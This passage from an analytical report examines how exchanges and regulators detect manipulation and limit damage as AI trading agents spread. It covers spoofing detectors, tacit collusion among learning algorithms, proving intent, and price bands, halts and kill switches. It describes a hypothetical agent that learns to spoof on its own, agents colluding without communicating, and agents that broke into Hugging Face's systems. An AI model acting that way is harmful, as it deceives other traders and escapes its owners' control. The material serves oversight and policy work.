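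Next, pattern detectors take measurements from the rebuilt book. A common one is the imbalance between the two sides,

I = (B − S)/(B + S)

where B is the number of shares wanted near the best price and S is the number for sale. It runs from −1, when there are only sellers, to 1, when there are only buyers. In the example it starts at 0, falls to −0.2 when the agent offers its shares, and jumps to 0.6 when the two bids arrive, since (24,000 − 6,000)/30,000 = 0.6.

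| Measurement | Value in the example | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance of the book | Rises from −0.2 to 0.6 | Somebody really wants to buy |
| Account's share of the visible demand | 83% | A large investor is trading a quiet share |
| Shares cancelled for each share sold | 10 | The trader quotes on both sides and few of its quotes trade |
| Time from sale to cancellation | 0.2 seconds | A program updates its quotes after every trade |
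| Movement of the midpoint between bid and ask | Up 3 cents, then back within 5 seconds of the cancellation | Chance, or a rumour that proved false |

Any one of these values is common, so a detector would normally raise an alert only when several occur together. Detectors also have to allow for market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell and cancel most of their orders as prices change. But a market maker that has just sold 2,000 shares usually wants to buy them back, so it might replace its bids with higher ones. The agent in the example withdraws its bids just when an honest market maker would have most use for them.

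The exchange's software then ranks the alerts so that analysts can start with the most serious. A single episode worth $80 would rank low. But suppose the same account had 40 such episodes in a week. In 38 of them, it cancelled its large bids within half a second of a sale, though at other times it left bids of that size in place for a minute or more. That difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the account would move up the list.

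An analyst reviews the alert by replaying the order book, checking for news and looking up who was behind the orders. The analyst may ask the exchange member that sent them for an explanation. If the answer is unconvincing, the exchange opens a case and gathers weeks of records. It can discipline its members under its own rules but usually has no such power over their customers. It therefore refers suspected offences to a regulator, which can demand documents and bring charges.

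Similar measurements have helped convict people. In 2015 an American jury found the futures trader Michael Coscia guilty in the first criminal trial for spoofing. On one exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with less than 0.1% of his large ones.

Much of this surveillance happens after the harm. In the United States, for example, brokers have until the next morning to send their records to the Consolidated Audit Trail, so a detector that depends on those records cannot interrupt an episode that lasts seven seconds.

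### How much the surveillance teams process

FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, publishes figures for the start and end of this process. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from its *Key Statistics*, and those for 2025 come from its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). A market event is a record such as an order, a change to an order, a cancellation or a trade.

| Year | Market events per day (billions) | Cases referred to other authorities |
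|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 315.4 | 1,781 |
| 2021 | 336.6 | 1,651 |
| 2022 | 521.0 | 1,615 |
| 2023 | 546.1 | 1,935 |
| 2024 | 716.0 | 1,369 |
| 2025 | 884.9 | 1,729 |

Assuming about 250 trading days a year, FINRA made one referral for every 128 billion events in 2025, compared with one for every 44 billion in 2020. The volume of events nearly tripled while referrals barely changed. Misconduct may not grow with the number of events, most of which are probably routine updates by automated traders. Or analysts may only have time for a fixed number of cases, which would mean that some misconduct FINRA would have pursued in 2020 now goes unexamined. The number of alerts would help distinguish these explanations, but FINRA's statistics don't include it. FINRA also describes the 2025 referrals slightly differently from the earlier ones, so the 2025 figure may not be strictly comparable.

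In Europe, much of the reporting of suspicious trading comes from the firms that handle the orders. EU law requires exchanges, and firms that professionally arrange or execute trades, to file suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) without delay, including for cancelled or changed orders, according to ESMA's *Report on STORs 2024* (2024). Regulation Tomorrow (2025) notes that the number of STORs across the EU fell slightly in ESMA's next report, with no major changes.

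Britain kept the same duty after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), received 3,806 of these reports in 2025. Insider dealing accounted for 3,124 and manipulation for 679, of which 449 involved shares. The FCA also accepts "market observations", a less formal way for firms to pass on suspicions they have no duty to report. It received 302 in 2025, nearly 200 of them about manipulation, according to Financial Institutions News (2026).

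Manipulation accounts for about 18% of the formal reports but about two-thirds of the observations. A likely reason is that a broker can spot insider dealing in one customer's account, such as a large purchase the day before a takeover, whereas the traders who notice manipulation are often its victims and don't know who is behind it. If so, brokers' reports are weak evidence of harm that AI agents do through the order book, and the exchange's own detectors matter more.

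Smaller markets refer far fewer cases. The Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), which monitors trading on the country's stock exchanges, referred 86 market-related cases in the year to March 2026, including 32 for manipulation and nine for insider trading, BLG (2026) reports. Australia's main exchange made 20 referrals in nine months, according to Capital Brief's *ASX made 20 ASIC referrals in last nine months*, but many concerned disclosures by listed companies. The Australian regulator has monitored trading itself since 2010. National totals therefore depend heavily on who monitors trading and what counts as a referral, so they are poor measures of how much misconduct occurs in a market.

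### Trading that no single exchange can follow

If the agent in the example had placed its bids on one exchange and sold its shares on another, the first exchange would have a record of large bids cancelled after 1.8 seconds, with no sale by the same account, and the second would have a record of an ordinary sale at a good price. Neither exchange could calculate the ratio of cancelled to sold shares or the time from sale to cancellation, the measurements that best distinguish spoofing from a change of mind.

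Splitting an order this way is easy because most large shares trade in many places. CIRO (2025) reports that only 52% of the volume in shares listed on the Toronto Stock Exchange traded on that exchange in the year to March 2025. A detector covering only that exchange would have missed nearly half the trading in its listings. CIRO monitors six exchanges and four alternative trading systems together, covering 544 million trades that year.

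FINRA does the same on a larger scale for 35 American stock and options exchanges. According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, it covers all trading in US-listed shares and options, running detectors it calls "patterns" on data from the audit trail and its own reporting systems. Because the audit trail identifies customers, the detectors can also connect a customer's bids through one broker to a sale through another.

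FINRA shares some results with the firms it oversees, and in 2025 it issued 240,000 "report cards" on 35 topics. One long-running series lists a firm's episodes of possible spoofing, including those that involve several exchanges. This is useful to a firm whose agent trades in many places through several systems, since the firm may not have compiled these episodes itself.

Manipulation can also involve more than one kind of asset. An agent that owned options on the share would profit from a three-cent rise without selling any shares, so its account on the stock exchange would contain only cancelled bids. CIRO recently extended its surveillance to interest-rate derivatives and now looks for manipulation of the Canadian benchmark rate that many of them depend on. Haque (2026) suggests in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* that AI could help track abuse across instruments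 and venues.

The EU has no equivalent of the American database. Each exchange keeps its own order records, and a national regulator that wants records from another country normally has to ask for them. A 2024 change to EU market-abuse law provides for regulators to share order data more routinely. Until this sharing works well, an agent that spreads its orders over exchanges in Paris, Amsterdam and Milan will be harder to follow than one that does the same in New York and Chicago.

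### AI as a tool of surveillance

Authorities increasingly use AI to check data, combine sources and find anomalies in trading, though Lim and colleagues found that adoption varies widely with each authority's resources. In 2025, FINRA spent $7.1 million improving its detectors and the systems around them, and another $6.4 million on analytics that included bringing generative AI into its regulatory work. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported in December that agencies were using AI to monitor financial exposures and communications.

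A statistical model can learn which combinations of measurements preceded confirmed cases and use them to rank new alerts. A language model is better suited to the later steps, where an analyst reads messages, compares a firm's explanation with its records and writes up the case. The FCA is considering this second use. In a draft speech for 22 October, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said AI agents could help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence while specialists made the difficult judgements, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026).

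The AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, warns about relying on language models at this stage. When data are missing or inconsistent, a model may fill the gap with a plausible detail, and the AFM argues that its output should count as evidence only if a person can trace it to the original records. In the spoofing example, an error of half a second in a model's summary could ruin the case by placing the cancellation before the sale.

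These sources describe spending, plans and permitted uses, but don't include tests of whether AI finds more abuse or wastes less of analysts' time. In Project Hertha, detection depended heavily on labelled examples of crime. Exchanges can learn from decades of confirmed spoofing cases, but they have almost no confirmed cases of harm by AI agents.

### Algorithms that learn to hold back

An AI agent that spoofs would set off much the same alerts as a person who does. Collusion between agents that never communicate is a harder problem for surveillance. The economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied such collusion in a 2025 working paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*.

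Dou and colleagues simulated a market using a standard economic model in which a few informed traders know what an asset is worth, other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price from the combined orders. The more the informed traders buy, the higher the price they pay. The researchers replaced the informed traders with programs that learned by trial and error. Each program estimated how profitable each order size was in each situation, usually chose the best, sometimes tried another, and updated its estimates from the result. The programs had access to past prices but not to each other's orders, and they had no instructions to cooperate.

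A simplified example with invented numbers shows what they stood to gain. Two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and the price rises by $1 for every 100 shares they buy in total.

| Shares each trader buys | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 333 each, when they compete | $106.67 | About $1,111 each |
| 250 each, when both hold back | $105.00 | $1,250 each |
| 375 for one and 250 for the other | $106.25 | About $1,406 and $938 |

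Both traders earn more when both hold back, but each could earn still more by buying extra while the other holds back. If nothing discouraged that, both would compete. Everyone else benefits from competition because it brings the price closer to the share's true value. At $105, someone who sells a share to the two traders receives $1.67 less than at the competitive price.

In the study, the programs learned to trade less aggressively and made higher profits than they would have by competing. This happened in two different ways. In one, which occurred when there was little random trading, an unexpected price was a sign that another program had probably bought too much. All the programs then traded aggressively for a while, which reduced everyone's profits, before they cut back again. The prospect of this response made it unprofitable for any program to trade aggressively on its own.

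When there was a lot of random trading, prices revealed too little for such a threat to work, but the programs still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. Large orders lose heavily when random trading moves the price the wrong way. After a few bad results with large orders, a program rated them poorly and largely stopped trying them, so it never learned that they were profitable on average. If it overestimated the profit from a cautious order, it kept using that order and corrected the mistake. Dou and colleagues call the use of threats artificial intelligence and the learning flaw artificial stupidity. In both cases the market became less liquid and prices contained less information.

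An exchange would find little to object to in any of these accounts. The programs place genuine orders, let them trade and don't contact one another. Each purchase moves the price in the right direction. The harm is that the programs buy less than competing traders would, and order records don't show the orders they never sent. The exchange cannot calculate this shortfall because it would need to know the asset's true value.

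Pooled records might still help an exchange detect collusion that depends on threats. It could look for a group of accounts that all trade more aggressively after an unexplained price movement and then ease off together. Many honest traders also react to sudden movements, so this pattern would be a reason to investigate, not proof of collusion. Collusion that comes from the learning flaw does not leave this pattern, because each program becomes cautious separately.

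The study does not show that this kind of collusion happens in real markets. The programs trained for millions of rounds against the same opponents in an unchanging market, while real firms revise their strategies and new competitors can enter when profits are high. The programs were also much simpler than language models. But collusion without communication is not limited to simple programs. In an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, agents based on language models set prices for competing sellers and soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices were.

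The AFM considers this tacit collusion a risk of self-learning trading algorithms and suggests that similar objectives at different firms could cause it. It advises supervisors to pay more attention to how models interact. Firms test their algorithms one at a time, and a program that learned to hold back from competing would probably pass, because its behaviour does harm only if rival programs do the same. A regulator could have several firms' programs trade together in a simulation and compare the prices with those from programs known to compete. Firms would probably resist, because they would have to hand over valuable software or at least give access to it.

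### Customers who trade in step

Brokers may already be encountering separately owned agents that act alike. Koltsova's *Your Next Toxic Flow Might Be Artificial* (June 2026) describes conversations in which brokers' risk staff reported "same timing, same size, same reaction to price" in the accounts of unrelated customers. She attributes many of these patterns to AI agents, which several trading platforms had begun to accept that year, and argues that staff should treat unusually consistent trading as a warning sign.

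This is industry testimony and weak evidence for Koltsova's explanation. She is a marketing specialist for companies that sell technology to financial firms. She names no broker and gives no number of accounts or data on how closely their trades matched. Accounts also traded in step before AI agents existed, because customers bought the same trading program, followed the same tipster, or one person secretly controlled several accounts. The pattern the brokers describe may therefore be real but have a different cause.

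Koltsova's brokers also have their own reasons to look for synchronised accounts. Many retail brokers of this type take the other side of their customers' trades, so they lose money when customers make it. Brokers call orders "toxic" flow when they lose money on them, for example because customers exploit a delay in the broker's prices. Exploiting such a delay may be legal. A broker that searches for synchronised accounts to protect its profits could develop a good detector and then use it against customers who have done nothing wrong.

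Still, the method Koltsova recommends fits the problem, because none of the accounts looks suspicious by itself and the broker has to compare them. It could measure how often two customers place similar orders within the same second, and compare that rate with the rate for randomly chosen pairs of customers who trade the same asset. To tell whether agents or a shared model are responsible, the broker would also need to know which accounts use agents and which model each agent runs on.

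Agents may also act together because somebody has deceived them all. The AFM cites a false post on X in April 2025 that said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. The account had just over 1,100 followers, but within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, went from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%. The White House denied the claim and the gain disappeared. The episode involved people and conventional algorithms, but the AFM expects systems that read the same unreliable sources to make such reactions more likely.

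If someone planted a story like this to manipulate agents, a detector looking for spoofing in the order book would find nothing, because the agents' orders would be genuine. The culprit might have placed only one order, a purchase shortly before the post. The AFM therefore wants surveillance to cover the information that trading systems read as well as the orders they send. An exchange could start by comparing the timing of a sudden burst of one-sided orders with news and social media posts, then check who had traded just beforehand. The exchange has the trading records, but it would need the social network's help to find out who wrote the post.

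### Proving intent when an agent places the orders

Even when surveillance works, a case may fail because many rules against market abuse depend on the trader's intent. American law defines spoofing in futures markets as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. In securities cases, prosecutors and regulators generally have to prove intent or recklessness. The intent requirement protects honest traders, who routinely cancel orders because prices change.

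Investigators can often find intent in the design of a conventional algorithm. At Coscia's trial, the programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia had wanted it to act like a decoy. The owner in the example at the start of this section gave no such instruction. It asked for the best price, and the agent found that placing large bids and then cancelling them helped. The AFM and FMSB both raise this possibility. The owner did not intend to spoof, and a court could not convict the agent because it is not a legal person. The company that built the model may not even know about the trade.

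An agent based on a language model may leave written reasoning. A log containing a plan to create false demand would be good evidence of how the orders came about, but not that the owner knew of the plan. A program that learned by trial and error leaves only numbers. The AFM accepts that establishing intent or reasoning after the event is complicated, and notes that a firm may be unable to explain why its model placed an order at a particular moment.

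One solution is to judge orders by their effect, as the EU's Market Abuse Regulation already largely does. It prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and regulators can impose fines without proving intent. The prohibition would cover the 20,000-share bid whether a person, a rule or an agent had decided on it. Intent still matters for criminal penalties, which EU countries must provide for serious, intentional cases.

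A fair objection to effect-based rules is that any large order its owner later cancels may have misled somebody. EU law deals with this by allowing a defence for people who had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. To use that defence, the owner of an AI agent has to give a legitimate reason for an order that the owner did not choose and may not understand. It seems reasonable to put this burden on the owner, who, unlike the exchange, can keep logs and decide not to use an agent whose orders it can't explain.

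A second solution is to hold owners responsible for what their agents do, regardless of anyone's intent. The AFM takes this position and says that using self-learning models does not reduce a firm's responsibility. It points to an existing EU rule that an investment firm's trading algorithms must not behave in unintended ways. Under that rule, a firm that says it never meant its agent to spoof is admitting that it failed to control the agent. The AFM also wants firms to show that their safeguards still work after retraining, which can weaken them.

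These duties apply to investment firms, but not to a private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account. The customer cannot test a model for manipulation, and a heavy fine for a tactic that the agent devised overnight would be harsh. But if the broker passes on a warning from the venue that the agent has placed and cancelled large bids around 38 of its sales, and the customer lets the agent continue, a regulator has much better evidence that the customer acted knowingly or recklessly. The broker would also find it harder to claim ignorance.

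Neither solution works well for collusion without communication. Traders who hold back from trading aggressively give no false signal, so a rule against misleading orders does not cover them. Competition law in the EU and the United States generally requires some agreement or coordination, and the programs that Dou and colleagues studied had none. Making owners liable does not help until the law defines what they are liable for, and it is hard to imagine a duty to trade as aggressively as a competitor would. The AFM has asked for a debate on whether authorities need further powers when interactions between models disrupt a market, but has not said what those powers should be.

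## Price limits, trading halts and kill switches

Rules on intent and liability apply after the harm. During trading, brokers and exchanges limit the damage with controls that respond to the size, rate or price of orders, regardless of why they were placed. These controls range from rejecting a single order to stopping the whole market.

### Controls on one order or one firm

| Control | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Main cost |
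|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade control | An order exceeds a limit on size, price or total exposure | Software, using limits set by the broker or exchange | Before the order can trade | Blocks some genuine orders |
| Message-rate limit | A member sends more messages per second than its allowance | Software, using the exchange's limit | Within a second | Can delay urgent cancellations |
| Kill switch | A firm loses control of its orders, or the exchange or a regulator suspends it | Usually a person | Moments, once somebody decides | Leaves the firm with shares it can't sell |
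| Price band | Orders would trade too far from the recent average price | A fixed rule | Blocks such trades at once and pauses trading after 15 seconds | Nobody can trade that share for at least five minutes |
| Market-wide halt | A share index falls by a set percentage in a day | A fixed rule | At once | Nobody can trade any share |

The market access rule of 2010, described in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), requires American brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Their controls must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a preset credit or capital limit, as well as apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size is out of range. These controls should stop an agent that keeps sending the same order, but they would not stop 2,000 savers' agents from selling $300 of shares each, because every order is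 small and the total of $600,000 is trivial for a large broker.

Exchanges also reject oversized orders, and a rejection can cause harm. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, describes a case from May 2018 in its *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading company. To move a client's 3.5 million shares from another bank, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff at first noticed only the rejected purchase, so they split it and got an order for 2 million shares in before the close, with no sale to balance it. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

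EU rules require every exchange to cap the number of orders a member can send per second. The cap mainly protects the exchange's computers. It also slows a runaway program, but it does not affect an agent that trades rarely. A market maker that reaches the cap when prices are moving fast may be unable to cancel its quotes, so others can trade with it at outdated prices.

The same rules require exchanges to have a kill switch, which cancels a member's open orders. An exchange can use it when a member can't cancel its own orders and asks for help, when erroneous duplicates appear in the order book, or after a suspension. The software works almost instantly, but somebody must first decide that the orders are a mistake, and a wrong decision is expensive. For example, a market maker that has just bought 50,000 shares needs its sell orders to get rid of them. Switching off a broker to stop one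 customer's agent would also stop the broker's other customers, unless the exchange can halt a single algorithm by its tag, as in India.

### A price band on a $50 share

In the United States, a rule called Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) requires trades in a share to stay within a band around its recent price. The SEC approved the rule, which is set out in the LULD Plan, as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019.

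Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $50 over the past five minutes. This average is the reference price. For companies in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 indexes whose shares closed above $3 the day before, the band extends 5% either side:

Lower limit = $50 − (0.05 × $50) = $47.50

Upper limit = $50 + (0.05 × $50) = $52.50

For most smaller companies the band is 10%, or $45 to $55 for a $50 stock. The 5% band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day, when prices tend to move more.

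Now suppose heavy selling begins at 10:04. The price drops to $49, then $48, until at 10:04:20 the lowest offer to sell is $47.50 and no buyers are left at that price. The share enters a "limit state". Buyers can still bid $47.40, but nobody can sell to them at that price. If, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares offered at $47.50 or the sellers cancel their offers, normal trading continues. Otherwise, at 10:04:35, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on every exchange. It can extend the pause by another five minutes.

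All of this follows a formula, with one exception. If buyers bid less than $47.50 and sellers ask for more than that, the share is not in a limit state, but it may not trade. The listing exchange can then use its judgement to declare a pause.

The band moves with the price, but the reference price changes only when the five-minute average has moved by at least 1%. If the average falls to $49.40, the lower limit falls to $46.93. A share that lost half a percent every minute would be down 20% after 45 minutes without reaching its lower limit, because the average would follow it down. Price bands catch only sudden movements, so they can miss a malfunctioning program that moves the price slowly.

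### Halting the whole market

The market-wide halt in the United States depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

These thresholds halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. An earlier version, based on points in the Dow Jones index, closed the market early on 27 October 1997. During a halt, an investor who needs cash cannot sell shares to raise it, and a firm that has sold options on shares cannot buy the shares to protect itself.

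### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report's finding that a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, at 2:32 p.m. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Panicky trading raises volume, so such a program sells faster as a market becomes more disorderly.

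By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), called stop logic, then paused trading for five seconds. Stop logic pauses trading if a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price has fallen to a set level, would move the E-mini by more than six points, about half a percent at the time. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction set the price at which trading resumed. The price stabilised and soon began to recover.

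CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing orders. The timing supports this, though buyers might have returned anyway. Stock exchanges had no common control of this kind. The New York Stock Exchange briefly suspended automatic trading in a share after a sharp price move, but other exchanges could keep trading it, and the prices of many shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The market-wide halt did not trigger because it then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones, which fell about 9%.

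CME Group disputes that the mutual fund company caused the crash. It points out that the company accounted for less than 5% of sales in the last three and a half minutes before the low, and sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and a large customer, but official figures also show that the company sold only about 35,000 contracts during the fall. Even so, those sales could have used up the demand before the final plunge. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally buy and resell within the day never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them.

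The program's owner could have acted first by setting a minimum price for it. The owner was also the only participant that knew 75,000 contracts were for sale. CME had a record of each order from the account, but the orders were small and legitimate, and CME could not tell from them how many more would follow.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost it more than $460 million. Knight later settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings that follow.

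Knight had installed new order-routing software, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still held a disused function called Power Peg, and the new software reused a setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once they had filled the original order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop. When 212 customer orders reached the server, it sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 companies. It was left with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

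No control at Knight blocked the orders. The unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could reject an order. Senior staff watched the position grow on a monitoring tool that did not display limits or raise alerts. Knight's engineers then removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

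Knight could have acted before any exchange. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the market opened, the exchanges also had evidence of a problem. In 37 of the shares, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. An exchange could have questioned Knight or cut it off, though each had records of only its own part of the trading. The SEC's findings concern Knight's conduct, so they do not establish whether any exchange tried to do either.

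The other venue controls would have helped less. Price bands were not yet in operation, and a program can move a price by 10% over 45 minutes without ever reaching a 5% limit. A message limit might not have stopped Knight's roughly 1,500 trades a second, because a firm of its size would have needed a high limit on a normal day. A kill switch for one participant suits this kind of failure best, because all the harmful orders came from one firm and pausing trading in individual shares would not have fixed its server. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

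### Citigroup's mistaken sale, 2 May 2022

Citigroup had many more controls than Knight, and they stopped most of a much larger mistake. On a British public holiday, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. Because a data feed was down, the field the trader used to check the value multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the price, so it displayed the expected figure with a minus sign in front.

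The system raised 711 warnings in a window that displayed 18 at a time. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader dismissed the rest, which were soft blocks that did not have to be read first. The hard blocks stopped more than half the basket. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, orders worth $196 billion went on to Citigroup's trading algorithm, while the FCA puts the figure at $189 billion. Controls in the algorithm suspended another $163 billion. The algorithm began selling the remainder in small pieces and had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled.

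Citigroup's controls stopped about 93% of the basket, and the trader's cancellation stopped most of the rest, but Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. A hard limit on the total value of a basket, which Citigroup's New York desk had used for about nine years, would have stopped the whole sale. A limit that suspended orders after a large price movement was in place but too loose, because staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it.

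People monitoring the orders did not help either. One team, covering for colleagues on holiday, failed to pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders, then searched the news for the cause of the falling prices. Another team emailed a warning at 9:31, but the trader had already cancelled the order at 9:10, about 15 minutes after entering it. The trader had noticed an odd position while checking a colleague's work.

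Mistaken orders from Citigroup sent the main Swedish share index down by as much as 8% in five minutes. Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reports that Nasdaq Stockholm had automatic halts for individual shares, each with its own threshold. When selling is spread over many shares, an index can fall a long way before many of them reach their thresholds. A halt based on the index might have stopped the fall sooner, but the exchange could not have known that the orders were a mistake, and it received only part of a basket that covered 13 countries. Citigroup had the whole basket in its own system before the first sale. A month later, Verena Ross, chair of the EU's markets regulator, said the crash showed a need to review temporary halts (Jones, 2022, *LME launches reporting of OTC positions after nickel chaos*).

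### Whether halts make panics worse

Fear of a trading halt can lead traders to sell before it begins. China introduced a market-wide halt at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January it fell 5% soon after opening, and its loss reached 7% within minutes of reopening. Trading ended less than half an hour after the day's opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

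The economists Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing explain how this can happen in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, investors disagree about the value of shares, and the optimists borrow money to buy more. Suppose an optimist has bought $200 of shares, half of them with borrowed money. In normal trading, she can sell a few whenever the price falls and use the proceeds to reduce her debt. During a halt she can't, and if the news gets bad enough, she could lose everything. So optimists sell as the price nears the threshold, to pay off their loans. The buyers are pessimists, who will only pay less, so the sales push the price down, increase volatility and make the halt more likely, which economists call the magnet effect.

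This result is theoretical and does not show how strong the effect is in real markets. AI agents could strengthen it. The thresholds are public, so an agent told to protect someone's savings might work out that it should sell before a halt. Agents that run on the same model might all sell at about the same point.

Defenders of halts can reply that China chose its thresholds badly. The threshold for closing the market for the day was only two percentage points beyond the one for a temporary halt, so anyone who had not sold by the time trading resumed had reason to hurry. The American thresholds are six and seven points apart. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days in March 2020, triggering a halt each time, but it did not reach the 13% threshold after trading resumed on any of them.

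Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, studied halts in individual securities between April and December 2016, using a sample of 10,000 financial instruments on EU trading venues. They found that prices were less volatile after a halt than before it. This is limited evidence that halts reduce volatility, because they begin at moments of extreme volatility, which calmer trading would usually follow anyway. To measure the effect of a halt, researchers would need to compare what follows it with what follows similar price movements that just failed to trigger one.

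The case for a short pause is strongest when buyers have temporarily disappeared, as they had from the E-mini market in 2010. The case for a halt is weaker when traders have time to anticipate it and expect to be unable to exit their positions for hours.

### A halt for faulty AI models

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggested that Project Logos, the central banks' simulated market, could help establish "whether guardrails are needed" in case faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, would limit or stop trading across a market (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*).

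The simulations could also explore whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, and whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. She did not propose a trigger or a design. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* made the idea sound more advanced than it was.

The simplest trigger would be a fall in prices across the market. That would be new in Britain, where exchanges rely mainly on halts for individual shares, but it would stop a crash whatever the cause, so the rule would not need to mention AI. A separate rule for AI is worth having only if it acts earlier or stops fewer people from trading.

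To do either, it would have to take account of who is selling. An exchange might look for a 3% fall within five minutes in which one model accounts for 90% of agents' sales, instead of its usual 40%. Exchanges cannot do this now, because orders do not include the name of the model. Such a pattern also would not prove that the model was faulty. The agents might be reacting correctly to bad news, in which case stopping them would keep the price too high. A person would need minutes to find out, so the automatic stop should be brief, and a person should decide whether to extend it.

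If an exchange could identify the model behind each order, it could block only the agents that use a particular model. Other traders could carry on, including buyers who might end the fall. But if the bad news turned out to be true, customers whose agents were blocked would be stuck with a falling share while everyone else sold. A broker could reduce this unfairness by letting those agents sell only when the customer approves each sale, which Robinhood already offers as an option. Customers who were asleep would still be stuck. Blocking one model might also leave much of the selling in place, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

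A pause also affects agents differently than people. People can use five minutes to find out what has happened and change their minds. An agent can reread the news in seconds, but if the news and its instructions haven't changed, it will probably reach the same decision.

Suppose that 800 of the 2,000 savers' agents have sold when a pause begins. The other 1,200 each still have $300 of shares to sell, so there will be $360,000 of sell orders when trading reopens. The pause has helped if new buyers have offered about that much at close to the old price, or if the company has denied the false report and the agents have read the denial. Otherwise, the price will probably fall to the next limit and trading will pause again. The halt could also add to the selling, because all the agents can read that trading has stopped and may treat it as more bad news. An agent told to sell after a 5% fall will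 still have reason to sell when it restarts, because the price will still be down 5%.

A pause achieves even less when a program is faulty. Knight's server would have gone on sending orders as soon as trading resumed. In such cases, it makes more sense to let an agent restart only after somebody has made a change, such as correcting its instructions, removing the false source or switching to another model. A trading firm could do this itself, but most private customers would need their broker or the model's provider to do it. The Bank of England and its partners could test this in their simulated market by running the same crash with no pause, with a pause alone, and with a pause during which the agents receive a correction.

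### Venues without a price

Even in finance, these controls don't suit every market. In a conference paper published by the ECB (2026), the economist Tobias Adrian warned that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in private or fragmented markets, where AI could speed up trading. If dealers trade a bond through private conversations, there may be no current price from which to calculate a band and no single operator that can stop trading.

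Payment networks, clouds and model APIs have no market price, but they have equivalents of the controls that exchanges place on individual customers. A spending cap works like a pre-trade control, a limit on requests per second works like an exchange's message cap, and suspending an account works like a kill switch. Hugging Face used something close to a kill switch when it cut off the agents that had broken into its systems.

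Price bands are harder to adapt. A share price combines everyone's orders into one number, so an exchange can notice a sudden change without knowing who caused it. A cloud provider could build a rough substitute from traffic. If its customers together normally send a hotel chain's website 20 requests a second, the provider could limit them to 200 and delay the rest. That would have kept the site working when the travel company's agent flooded it, even before anyone had identified the agent. But legitimate demand for a website can rise a hundredfold in a minute, such as when concert tickets go on sale, so a traffic limit would produce more false alarms than a 5% band on a large company's shares.

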